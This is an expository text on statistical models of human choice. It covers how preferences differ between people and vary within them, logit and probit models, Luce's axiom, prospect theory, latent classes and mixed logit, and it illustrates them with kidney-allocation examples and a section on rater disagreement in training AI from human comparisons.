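# Predicting human choices when preferences differ between people and conflict within them

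## Choice data and the ways preferences vary

A choice model assigns each option in a set a probability of being chosen. The idea dates to the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone studied food preferences. Economists later used choice models to forecast demand. Daniel McFadden, for example, used data on how people already travelled to predict ridership on the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before the system existed. Psychologists use choice models to test theories of how people decide, and developers of AI systems now use them to learn from human judgments.

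Choices are hard to predict because they vary for more than one reason. Different people want different things. The same person also chooses differently when the context changes, and sometimes answers an identical question differently even when nothing has changed. Recorded choices combine these sources of variation, and much of the work in choice modelling goes into separating them.

### One kidney, two patients

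Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants from an online panel which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient came with a short list of features, meaning measured properties of an option. One of the pairs looked like this:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
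| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

Researchers have repeatedly studied how people choose which of two patients should receive an organ. For example, patient A would gain more years of life and has more dependents, while patient B has waited longer and could work more. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives some of the reasons for studying this choice: algorithms already influence who receives which organ, donors are far scarcer than patients, and deciding who should come first is ethically hard.

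*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) represents a patient as a list of numbers $x$, one per feature. A recorded choice is a triple $(x_1, x_2, r)$, with $r = 1$ if the person picked the first patient and $r = 0$ otherwise. The goal is to predict $H(x_1, x_2)$, the probability that the person picks the first patient. Nobody observes $H$ directly. Each answer is only a 0 or a 1, so someone who chose almost at random can leave the same record as someone who had no doubt.

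The instructions participants receive also affect what their recorded choices mean. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers told participants to bear in mind that they were recommending policies for future kidney decisions, which is different from saying whom they would personally favour.

### One person's answer and a population's share

Some users of a choice model want to know what one person will choose next. Others want the share of a population that will choose each option. Write $p_i(A,B)$ for the probability that person $i$ picks A over B. The population share is the average over all $N$ people:

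$$P(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(A,B)$$

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that the same average, a 60% share for A, can come from two very different populations. In one, each person picks A with probability 0.6. In the other, 60% of people pick A every time and the rest never do. A hospital board that only wants to know how the public leans can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone predicting one doctor's answer. In the first population, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time, while in the second, a forecaster who has seen the doctor's earlier answer is always right.

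Real data tend to fall in between. In the pair above, 63% of the answers favoured patient A. If every participant had chosen A with that same probability each time, each would have given their own more frequent answer roughly 65% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measured about 86%, so much of the split, though not all, comes from differences between people.

### Where the variation comes from

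Stable differences between people are called heterogeneity. People can differ in the weight they give each feature, with one participant caring most about years of life gained and another about dependents. They can also differ in the rule they use. Cousins and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, while others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the patient with more. A model that assumes everyone uses the same rule with different weights will miss differences in the rules themselves.

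To detect heterogeneity in preferences, researchers need many choices from each person, over pairs whose features vary independently. Boerstler and colleagues showed each participant 60 pairs per session, for up to ten sessions, and drew most of the feature values at random. With one choice per person, heterogeneity still affects the data, but researchers can't distinguish it from noise.

Repeat inconsistency is when one person gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. Only repeated questions can reveal it, so the experimenters included six of the 60 pairs in every session. Between presentations they randomly swapped which patient appeared on the left and reshuffled the order of the features, so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their old answer from memory. A person who always favours the patient on the left will look inconsistent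 under this design, despite following a regular pattern, because the experimenters chose to count the swapped versions as the same question.

That catch is an instance of a context effect: a change in choice caused by the other options offered or by how the question is put, with the compared options unchanged. The cleanest test adds an option and watches the old ones. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, give the relevant condition, regularity, which requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. If the set $S'$ contains everything in $S$ and more, then for every option $a$ in $S$

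$$P(a \mid S') \le P(a \mid S)$$

Adding an option sometimes makes people more likely to choose one that was already available. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% did, but the nice pen's share rose to 46%. The kidney version would add a third patient who resembles A but is a little worse off on every feature, and then check whether A gains votes from B.

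If adding the plain pen raises no individual's probability of taking the nice pen, it can't raise the average either. So when regularity fails in pooled data, and the two groups are comparable, it must also fail for at least some of the people in them. Mixing people with different tastes can't produce this failure, although it can make pooled choices intransitive even when each person's choices are transitive.

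### A cycle that exists in nobody

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When a person must choose between each pair of three options, there are eight possible sets of answers, all listed in *Extracting preference relations from data* (de Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio, 2025). Two of these sets are intransitive because they form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce a circle one time in four, so a single circle from one person is weak evidence that their preferences are intransitive.

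A circle in pooled answers is weaker evidence still. Take three hypothetical patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose a third of the public looks only at years gained, a third only at dependents and a third only at waiting time. Their rankings, from first to last, are ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. Across the whole public, two thirds prefer A to B (those who look at years gained or waiting time), two thirds prefer B to C (years gained or dependents) and two thirds prefer C to A (dependents or waiting time).

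Every person in this public has transitive preferences and would give the same answers tomorrow, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century as a paradox of voting. It matters for choice models because an analyst who reads the pooled shares as one typical person's answers will wrongly conclude that people's individual preferences are inconsistent.

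There is a limit to how far this excuse stretches. Any mixture of people with strict, transitive rankings satisfies

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1$$

an inequality that *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies to language models as well as to people. The reason is short. For one person with a fixed ranking each term is 0 or 1, and the total could reach 2 only if A beat B, B beat C and A lost to C, which transitivity forbids. Averaging over people can't push the total past 1. The three-group example gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit, so any stronger symmetrical cycle would need another explanation. Si has an example that breaks the limit with no cycle in sight: shares of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and only 0.6 for A over C. No mixture of consistent people yields those numbers. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could.

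Milder versions appear in real data. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If everyone shared one scale of liking, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. A population of consistent people reproduces all three figures if 39% of them put fruit snacks first, so the result need not mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. In this dataset and in another on judgments of image similarity, differences between people were enough to explain the violations well.

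The same arithmetic applies to one person's choices over time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used up to 15 choices per pair from each participant to test whether that person's answers could come from switching between several transitive rankings. It found that people with damage to this region at the front of the brain had preferences that shifted from one occasion to the next but were still transitive. A study therefore has to test separately for inconsistency across repeated choices and for intransitivity.

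### Pooled choices in AI training

Developers of language models face all of these issues when they train on human comparisons. Raters pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, to predict those picks, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Averaging is sensible if the conflicts are random slips, but if raters have different preferences, it settles their dispute by a rule that nobody openly chose.

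Developers therefore need to know which it is, and they can't learn this from one comparison per rater. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings reflect no preference at all. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend repeating items across sessions, varying the wording of equivalent items and randomising the order of presentation.

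They acknowledge that even that leaves a gap. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another always as "emotionally supportive". Both pass every consistency test, but they disagree about what the question means.

### Scoring a prediction

A sufficiently flexible model can reproduce any set of past choices by memorising it. Researchers therefore test models on held-out data, meaning choices they did not use to fit the model. Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each participant on 70% of that person's answers, test it on the other 30%, and repeat this 20 times.

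Which data to hold out for testing depends on what the model is for. Halpern and colleagues want a reward model to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people, but testing on more answers from people in the training data doesn't measure how well it generalises to new people. Repeated questions can also distort the test, because if the same pair appears in both the training and test sets, a model can score well on it by memorising the answer.

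Percentage accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the option with the highest predicted probability was the one the person picked. It is easy to read and rather crude: a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% count the same. The other common scores use the probability itself. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model gave to the choice actually made in case $k$, out of $n$ cases with two options each. Then

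$$\text{squared error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-q_k)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln q_k$$

Lower is better for both squared error and log loss, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A model that gave a 1% probability to what happened has a squared error of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.6, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

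The three-group public shows how much the scores depend on what the forecaster knows. Draw a person and a pair of patients at random:

| Forecast | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every option | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| The true population shares | 67% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Each person's own ranking | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The forecast in the middle row predicts the population share exactly but is wrong about one person in three. If the target were that share, squared error would compare the predicted share with the observed one, and the forecast would score zero.

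### Three families of model

Utility models give each option a number, usually computed from its features, and convert these numbers into choice probabilities. Decision trees and simple rules instead use a few yes-or-no questions or a count of advantages, which is closer to what many participants say they do. Learned models, such as neural networks and language models, get both their form and their parameters from data.

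None of these avoids the problem of pooling by itself. The simplest utility model gives each patient one number, shared by everybody. When it is fitted to the three-group public by minimising log loss, the symmetry of the cycle makes all three numbers equal. The model then forecasts 50% for every pair, as in the top row of the table, even though nobody in that public is undecided.

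## Utility models: turning scores into choice probabilities

The model that forecast 50% for every pair gave each patient one number and ignored the patient's features. Most utility models compute that number from the features, so they can also score patients whom nobody has compared yet. The usual recipe is a weighted sum. If option $j$ has features $x_{j1}, x_{j2}, \dots$ and feature $k$ carries weight $\beta_k$, its utility is

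$$v_j = \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk}$$

Someone comparing the two kidney patients from earlier might give 0.2 points to each year of life gained, 0.5 to each elderly dependent, 0.25 to each year of waiting, and none to working hours or body weight. With these invented weights, patient A scores 7.25 and patient B scores 6.25. A gets 1 point more for years of life gained and 0.5 more for dependents, while B gets 0.5 more for time spent waiting.

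If the person always chose the option with the higher score, they would never choose B. To allow for the times they do, the model adds a random amount $\varepsilon_j$ to each score, and the person chooses the option with the highest total $U_j = v_j + \varepsilon_j$. This is a random utility model, provided that the distribution of these totals doesn't depend on which options are on offer.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two interpretations of the random amount. Psychologists such as Thurstone and, later, R. Duncan Luce treated a person's choice as inherently random. McFadden assumed that each person's choice is determined, and that the randomness reflects what the analyst doesn't know about that person's tastes and circumstances. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalled starting from a population with varied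 tastes, in which the costs of the options determine the point where people switch from one to another.

Both readings lead to the same formulas, but only the psychologists' version allows the same person to answer differently the second time.

### From noise to the logit formula

To get probabilities from the model, we have to choose a distribution for the noise. The logit model uses the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) motivates the Gumbel using the statistics of extremes, where it describes the largest of many random quantities. Its main advantage, though, is that it makes the algebra tractable.

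Suppose option $i$'s total comes to $t$. It wins if every other total is below $t$. The noise terms are independent, so the probability of that is a product over the other options:

$$\prod_{j \ne i} \exp\left(-e^{-(t - v_j)}\right)$$

The density of option $i$'s own total at $t$ is $e^{-(t-v_i)}\exp(-e^{-(t-v_i)})$. Its second factor is exactly the one missing from the product. Multiplying the two expressions and writing $S = \sum_j e^{v_j}$ gives

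$$e^{v_i}\, e^{-t} \exp\left(-S e^{-t}\right)$$

It remains to add this up over every possible $t$. Substituting $z = e^{-t}$ turns the sum into an easy integral:

$$P(i) = e^{v_i} \int_0^\infty e^{-Sz}\, dz = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

This is the logit formula. With two options it becomes

$$P(A,B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If $w = e^v$ is an option's strength, the same expression becomes $w_A/(w_A + w_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

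The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the utilities, so adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change them. The one-point gap between the kidney patients gives A a probability of 0.73. B still has a 27% chance of being chosen, despite the lower score, because the noise is large compared with the gap. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, according to the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a page for travel forecasters.

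### Thurstone's version

Thurstone had used normal noise in 1927. If the noise in A and B has standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference between the totals is also normal, and

$$P(A,B) = \Phi\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Models of this type go by the name of probit. In the simplest case the noise is independent and equally large for every option, and then the choice between probit and logit hardly matters. The table sets the normal noise so that the two agree at a gap of 1.

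| Utility gap | Logit | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9999 |

An experimenter would need several thousand answers to distinguish a choice probability of 0.88 from one of 0.89. The logit and normal models differ noticeably only in the tails, where the logit predicts that people will choose the lower-utility option about once in 400 choices and the normal model predicts about once in 9,000. A few careless clicks can therefore make the normal model look much worse under log loss.

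In Thurstone's formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in the two options. A higher $\rho$ shrinks the denominator, so the better option is chosen more often for the same gap in utility. The basic logit has no such term, which causes several of its problems.

### What one scale rules out

Suppose people choose A over B with probability 0.73 and B over C with probability 0.73. In the logit model, each probability implies a gap of 1 between the two options' scores. The gaps add up, so A scores 2 above C, and the probability of choosing A over C is 0.88. If the model is right, the analyst doesn't need to observe that third pair. With 100 patients there are 4,950 pairs, but 99 well-chosen ones are enough to determine all the gaps.

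The same arithmetic implies that majorities can't form a cycle. It also implies that if A beats B more than half the time, and B beats C more than half the time, then A beats C at least as often as either of those. This second restriction holds whenever the choice probability depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, so it doesn't require the Gumbel distribution.

In the snack data that Si reanalysed, multiplying the odds for KitKat over M&M's by the odds for M&M's over fruit snacks predicts that KitKat is chosen over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but the observed rate was 61%. Better estimates of the three utilities can't fix this mismatch, because any set that fits two of the pairs gets the third wrong.

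### Fitting the weights

Analysts usually estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of weights, the model gives a probability to each choice that people made, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. The estimate is the set of weights that maximises this likelihood. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, this is the same as minimising log loss on the fitting data.

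If 73 of 100 people pick patient A, the likelihood of a probability $p$ is $p^{73}(1-p)^{27}$. It peaks at $p = 0.73$, so the estimated utility gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or 0.99. With many pairs and several features, a computer searches for the weights that maximize the likelihood. This search is easy for a logit with a weighted-sum utility because any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. At the best weights, the average years gained, dependents and waiting time of the chosen patients match the averages the model predicts.

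The method can't produce a finite estimate for people who are too predictable. If a participant always picks the patient with more years to gain, increasing the weight on years always brings the predicted probabilities of those choices closer to 1 and raises the likelihood, so the estimate grows without limit. Analysts commonly add a penalty on large weights to prevent this. The problem often arises when they fit a separate model to each person, and it would occur for every member of the three-group public.

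### Luce's axiom and the second bus

Luce arrived at the same formula from the other direction. In 1959 he proposed as an axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is easy to see that the logit obeys it, because the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_B}}$$

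The property is useful in forecasting. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, points out that an analyst can estimate the weights from existing goods and then predict how many people will buy a new one from its characteristics alone. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the property also lets an analyst estimate the parameters that concern two options using only data from people who chose either of them.

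But Luce's axiom fails when options resemble each other. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for the paint. The axiom keeps the ratio of drivers to blue bus passengers at one to one, and the two buses must have equal shares, so it predicts a third for each option. This would mean that a sixth of all commuters stop driving because of a bus that differs only in color. The sensible forecast is that half still drive and a quarter take each bus. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this type of objection in 1960, a year after Luce's book.

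The same problem arises when a bus is withdrawn. Suppose the shares start at their sensible values, with half of travellers driving and a quarter taking each bus, and the red bus is then removed. The axiom keeps the ratio of car to blue bus at two to one, so two thirds of the red bus's passengers would have to start driving. The car's share would rise from a half to two thirds, although nothing about driving or the blue bus has changed.

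The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. Whatever makes a commuter dislike the blue bus today, such as the walk to the stop, also applies to the red bus, but the logit draws noise separately for each, which gives the buses an extra chance to beat the car. Betancourt reasonably notes that if the second bus shortens the wait or frees up seats, some drivers should switch, and a probability of one third for each option may be close to correct.

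One repair is to put similar options in a group, or nest, whose members share some of their noise. In the nested logit, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the members are. When all three utilities are equal, the car's share is

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\lambda}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the buses are fully independent and the car gets a third of the choices. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 the buses become duplicates, and the shares approach a half for the car and a quarter for each bus, as in EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models*. Analysts estimate $\lambda$ from data, but they must first decide which options to group together.

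*A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) returns to normal noise and lets it be correlated across options. This makes the model more flexible but harder to compute, because the probabilities no longer have a simple formula and must be approximated by simulation when there are many options. Mixed logit, which averages the logit formula over people with different weights, also doesn't have to obey Luce's axiom, but it still satisfies regularity, according to Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2*. The other repairs satisfy regularity too, so none of these models can explain how adding a plain pen made a nice pen more popular.

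Choosing between these models requires data on how people's choices change when an option is added or removed. Betancourt stresses that observations from a single set of options can't reveal how people would substitute one option for another.

### Indifferent or erratic?

So far the noise has had a fixed size. Let $s$ be its scale, so that a larger $s$ means more noise:

$$P(A,B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)/s}}$$

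The probability of choosing an option depends only on the ratio of its utility advantage to the scale of the noise. One doctor may barely care which patient gets the kidney, giving A an advantage of 0.5 with noise of scale 1. Another may care a great deal but choose erratically, giving A an advantage of 2 with noise of scale 4. The ratio is 0.5 for both, so both choose A with probability 0.62.

Asking the two doctors the same question again doesn't help tell them apart, because if each answer is a fresh draw, both contradict themselves 47% of the time. Asking about more pairs of options doesn't help either, as long as the second doctor's weights are all four times the first doctor's. More generally, Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that data identify only the product of each weight and the scale, which is the inverse of $s$, so analysts usually set the scale to 1 and estimate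 the weights.

Noise in a person's choices scales all their weights by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio between two weights. In the kidney example, a dependent is worth 0.5 points and a year of life 0.2, so one dependent offsets two and a half years. These ratios are safer to compare between people than the raw weights. If online participants have weights half as large as doctors' weights, they may care half as much, or they may be clicking faster and choosing less consistently.

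We can estimate how noisy one person's choices are relative to another's only by assuming that something about their utilities is the same. Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even when it can't be estimated, and that this matters when applying a model. A model fitted to careful answers in an interview will probably give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 for hurried decisions on a ward, even if the doctors' priorities are the same in both places.

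### More realistic utilities

A weighted sum of features is a poor description of some choices, and gambles are the best-studied case. Expected utility theory values a gamble by weighting the utility of each prize by its probability:

$$v = \sum_i p_i\, u(w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a prize, $p_i$ its probability and $u$ a function that usually flattens out as the prize grows, so that the second hundred dollars adds less than the first. A 19% chance of \$23.50 and a 94% chance of \$4.75 both pay about \$4.47 on average. If $u$ is the square root, the riskier gamble is worth 0.92 and the safer one 2.05, so the theory predicts most people will take the safer one.

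Expected utility takes probabilities at face value, and people often don't. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes both parts of the formula. A value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, typically the person's current position, and a weighting function replaces the probabilities. The 1992 versions are

$$u(w) = \begin{cases} w^{\alpha} & w \ge 0 \\ -\ell\,(-w)^{\alpha} & w < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

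For the median participant, Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\alpha = 0.88$, $\ell = 2.25$ and, for gains, $\gamma = 0.61$. A loss therefore counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A 1% chance of winning gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 94% chance a weight of only 77%. For gambles with several prizes, the 1992 theory applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least \$10, so that it never predicts a preference for a gamble that is worse in every respect.

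Those estimates reverse the earlier comparison. The risky gamble is now worth 4.09 and the safe one 3.05, because the weighting function overweights the 19% chance and underweights the 94% chance.

Prospect theory changes how utility is calculated but not how noise affects choices. To predict how often people choose each gamble, researchers still have to put its values into something like the logit formula, and the resulting model still can't produce any choice pattern that a single utility scale rules out.

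### Noise that depends on the comparison

Nearly everyone would take \$5 over \$4.99. A logit that counts each dollar as one point predicts that only 50.2% would, because the options differ by just 0.01 points. People find this choice easy because one option is better and the other has no advantage to offset that. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds on this observation with a model in which choices become noisier when people have to weigh one option's advantages against the other's.

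In their model a person receives a noisy signal about which option is better and follows it. The signal is more reliable when the following ratio is further from zero:

$$r = \frac{v_A - v_B}{\sum_k |\beta_k (x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})|}$$

The numerator of $r$ is the utility gap, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on every feature. For the kidney patients the differences are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap is 1, the total is 2 and $r$ is one half. If B instead matched A on everything except for five fewer years gained, the gap would still be 1, but the total would also be 1, so $r$ would reach its maximum of 1. The logit predicts a 73% chance of choosing A in both cases. With the settings that Shubatt and Yang use in their simulations, their model predicts 65% in the first case and 100% in the second.

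This loosens the restriction that the snack data violated. A may now beat C less often than A beats B. The probability that A beats C only has to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, that A beats B and that B beats C, unless all three are equal. The snack data meet this condition, because KitKat beat fruit snacks 61% of the time, slightly more than the 58% for M&M's over fruit snacks. Si's hypothetical shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 are still impossible, so this kind of difficulty can't explain every failure of a single scale.

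To test the idea, Shubatt and Yang looked at whether people contradict themselves more often when $r$ is close to zero. They used three sets of choices:

- In the first, participants picked phone plans with two to four types of fee on behalf of a customer with known data usage. One plan was always cheaper overall, so the experimenters knew the true utility gap. There were 662 different problems.
- In the second, participants chose between payments of \$1 to \$40 at delays of up to two years, in 1,097 problems.
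- The third combined existing data on nearly 10,000 lottery problems, with over a million choices.

In the two new experiments, each participant made 50 choices, ten of them repeats. People reversed their choices on about 5% of the easiest phone-plan problems and more than four times as often on the hardest. The reversal rate for delayed payments showed a similar fourfold rise. For lotteries, it rose from 16% to nearly 30%, but participants saw those repeats in immediate succession, so the levels aren't comparable.

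With the phone plans, the experimenters could hold the exact difference in value constant, and the pattern did not change. This is the best evidence that the pattern doesn't arise just because the options in hard problems are almost equally good. Differences between people can't explain it either, because each reversal is within one person and participants received their problems at random.

Shubatt and Yang then compared their model with models that modify the utility but keep logit noise. The table gives the share of the variation in choice rates across problems that each model explains.

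| Choices | Best rival | Rival | Shubatt and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | Relative thinking (a difference counts less when the range is wide) | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Delayed payments | Hyperbolic discounting (impatience is greatest over short delays) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 0.59 | 0.72 |

A simpler version, which values each lottery at its average payout with no curved utility or probability weighting, explains 0.65 of the variation. That is more than prospect theory explains, and the simpler version uses far fewer parameters. For lotteries, at least in these data, a better account of the noise helped more than a better account of the utility. For phone plans the advantage is slight, and combining the two models raises the figure to 0.42, so relative thinking explains some variation that difficulty does not. The model's completeness, meaning the share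 of the achievable improvement it attains, is 70% for phone plans and over 90% for the other two.

These scores are for pooled choice rates, not predictions for individuals. The exact measure of difficulty is also less certain than the general idea. When Shubatt and Yang replaced the sum at the bottom of the ratio with other measures of distance, the model fit the phone plan choices about equally well overall. They prefer the sum because the alternatives wrongly predict that error rates differ among problems where one plan is better on every feature.

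Shubatt and Yang's last experiments concern prospect theory's weighting function, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated by finding the sure amount of money that people considered as good as each gamble. Shubatt and Yang argue that when a gamble is hard to compare with sure money, people's answers move towards the middle of the sure amounts on offer. For the 19% chance of \$23.50, the middle of a list from zero to the top prize is \$11.75, far above the average payout, so the gamble looks too attractive.

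If that is right, changing the unit should change the result. In an experiment with 151 people, participants usually chose the safe gambles but put higher prices on the risky ones. Other participants stated what chance of winning \$24 would be as good as each gamble, and their answers favored the safe ones. In a further experiment with 302 people, the whole weighting curve reversed. People showed the usual overweighting of small chances when they valued gambles in money, but underweighted them when they valued gambles in probabilities. At least part of the curve therefore comes from the way researchers ask. A forecaster who used the 1992 estimates to predict the choice between the 19% and the 94% gamble would predict the wrong one.

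## Modelling differences between people

Suppose people choose between a patient who would gain more years of life and one who has more dependents. For half of them, the first patient's utility is 2 points higher than the second's, and for the other half it is 2 points lower. Everyone follows the logit formula, so each person picks the patient they prefer 88% of the time.

A pooled model gives every patient the same utilities, so the best gap it can use here is zero. It then predicts 0.5 for each patient and has a log loss of 0.69. A forecaster who knew each patient's gap would be right 88% of the time, with a log loss of 0.37. The remaining loss comes from patients' own inconsistency, so no model of the differences between them can remove it.

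### Traits that shift the weights

The simplest remedy is to let observed traits, such as age or occupation, change the weights. If person $i$ has traits $z_{i1}, z_{i2}, \dots$, the weight on feature $k$ becomes

$$\beta_{ik} = \beta_k + \sum_q \gamma_{kq} z_{iq}$$

An analyst who suspects that older people care more about waiting time adds one parameter $\gamma$ for the interaction between age and waiting time and estimates it with the model's other parameters. One choice per person is enough, because everyone with the same trait contributes to the same estimate. The model can also predict the choices of anyone whose traits are known.

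How much it helps to include people's traits in a model depends on how well those traits separate people who choose differently. Suppose half of the public is over 60, and 70% of them favour the first of two patients, compared with 30% of younger people. Without age, the best forecast is a 50% chance that any given person favours the first patient. With age, the forecast is 70% for people over 60 and 30% for younger people. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but log loss only falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

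Adding personal traits to a model can also make its predictions worse. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, added sex, age and income to a logit model of how people travel. In one of five test rounds, a few people with an unusual combination of traits chose options that the model had given a probability below one in a million. This raised the average log loss over all five rounds from 0.44 to 0.59, although the loss hardly changed in the other four.

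### Latent classes

Often no recorded trait explains why people disagree. A latent class model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights, and that the analyst can't see who belongs to which. If class $q$ makes up a share $\pi_q$ of the population and predicts option $j$ with probability $P_q(j)$, the forecast for a stranger is

$$P(j) = \sum_q \pi_q P_q(j)$$

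To find the classes, the analyst uses the fact that one person's answers tend to go together. Each class gives a probability to a person's whole record, which is the product of the probabilities of that person's answers $j_1, \dots, j_T$. The model then averages over the classes:

$$L = \sum_q \pi_q \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_q(j_t)$$

The computer searches for the shares and weights that make everyone's records most likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a person belongs to each class, which is proportional to the class's share times the probability of the person's record in that class. In the two-group example, someone who picks the first patient once has an 88% chance of belonging to the group that favours that patient, and the chance rises to 98% if they pick the same patient twice.

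Traits can also enter a latent class model by changing a person's probability of belonging to each class, as they do in *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid. Classes can differ in their decision rule as well as their weights. But the model treats everyone within a class as identical, and each extra class adds a full set of weights to estimate.

### Mixed logit

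Mixed logit replaces the handful of classes with a continuous distribution of weights. If $f(\beta \mid \theta)$ describes how common each set of weights $\beta$ is, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta$$

The fraction is the ordinary logit formula for a person with weights $\beta$, and the integral averages it over the population. The analyst now estimates $\theta$, which typically contains the means and spreads of the weights, instead of the weights themselves.

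This integral has no simple formula, so the computer approximates it by simulation. For a trial value of $\theta$, it draws many sets of weights from $f$, computes the logit probability for each and takes the average. When each person made several choices, the same draw has to apply to all of them, so the computer multiplies the probabilities of those choices before averaging. It then adjusts $\theta$ and repeats the process until the likelihood stops rising. Hess and van Cranenburgh used 5,000 draws per person.

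The predicted share of people choosing an option should be the average of their individual probabilities, not the probability calculated from their average weights. If half of the people have a gap of 4 and half a gap of 0, the true share is the average of 0.98 and 0.50, which is 0.74. Applying the logit formula to the average gap of 2 gives 0.88 instead.

Averaging over people also reduces the red bus problem, because the population can violate Luce's axiom even though each simulated commuter obeys it. Suppose half of commuters rate the bus 2 points above the car and half rate it 2 points below. Adding an identical red bus cuts the car's share from 50% to 43%, whereas the plain logit predicts 33%. With gaps of 5 points, the car's share stays just under 50%, because the new bus takes nearly all its passengers from the old one.

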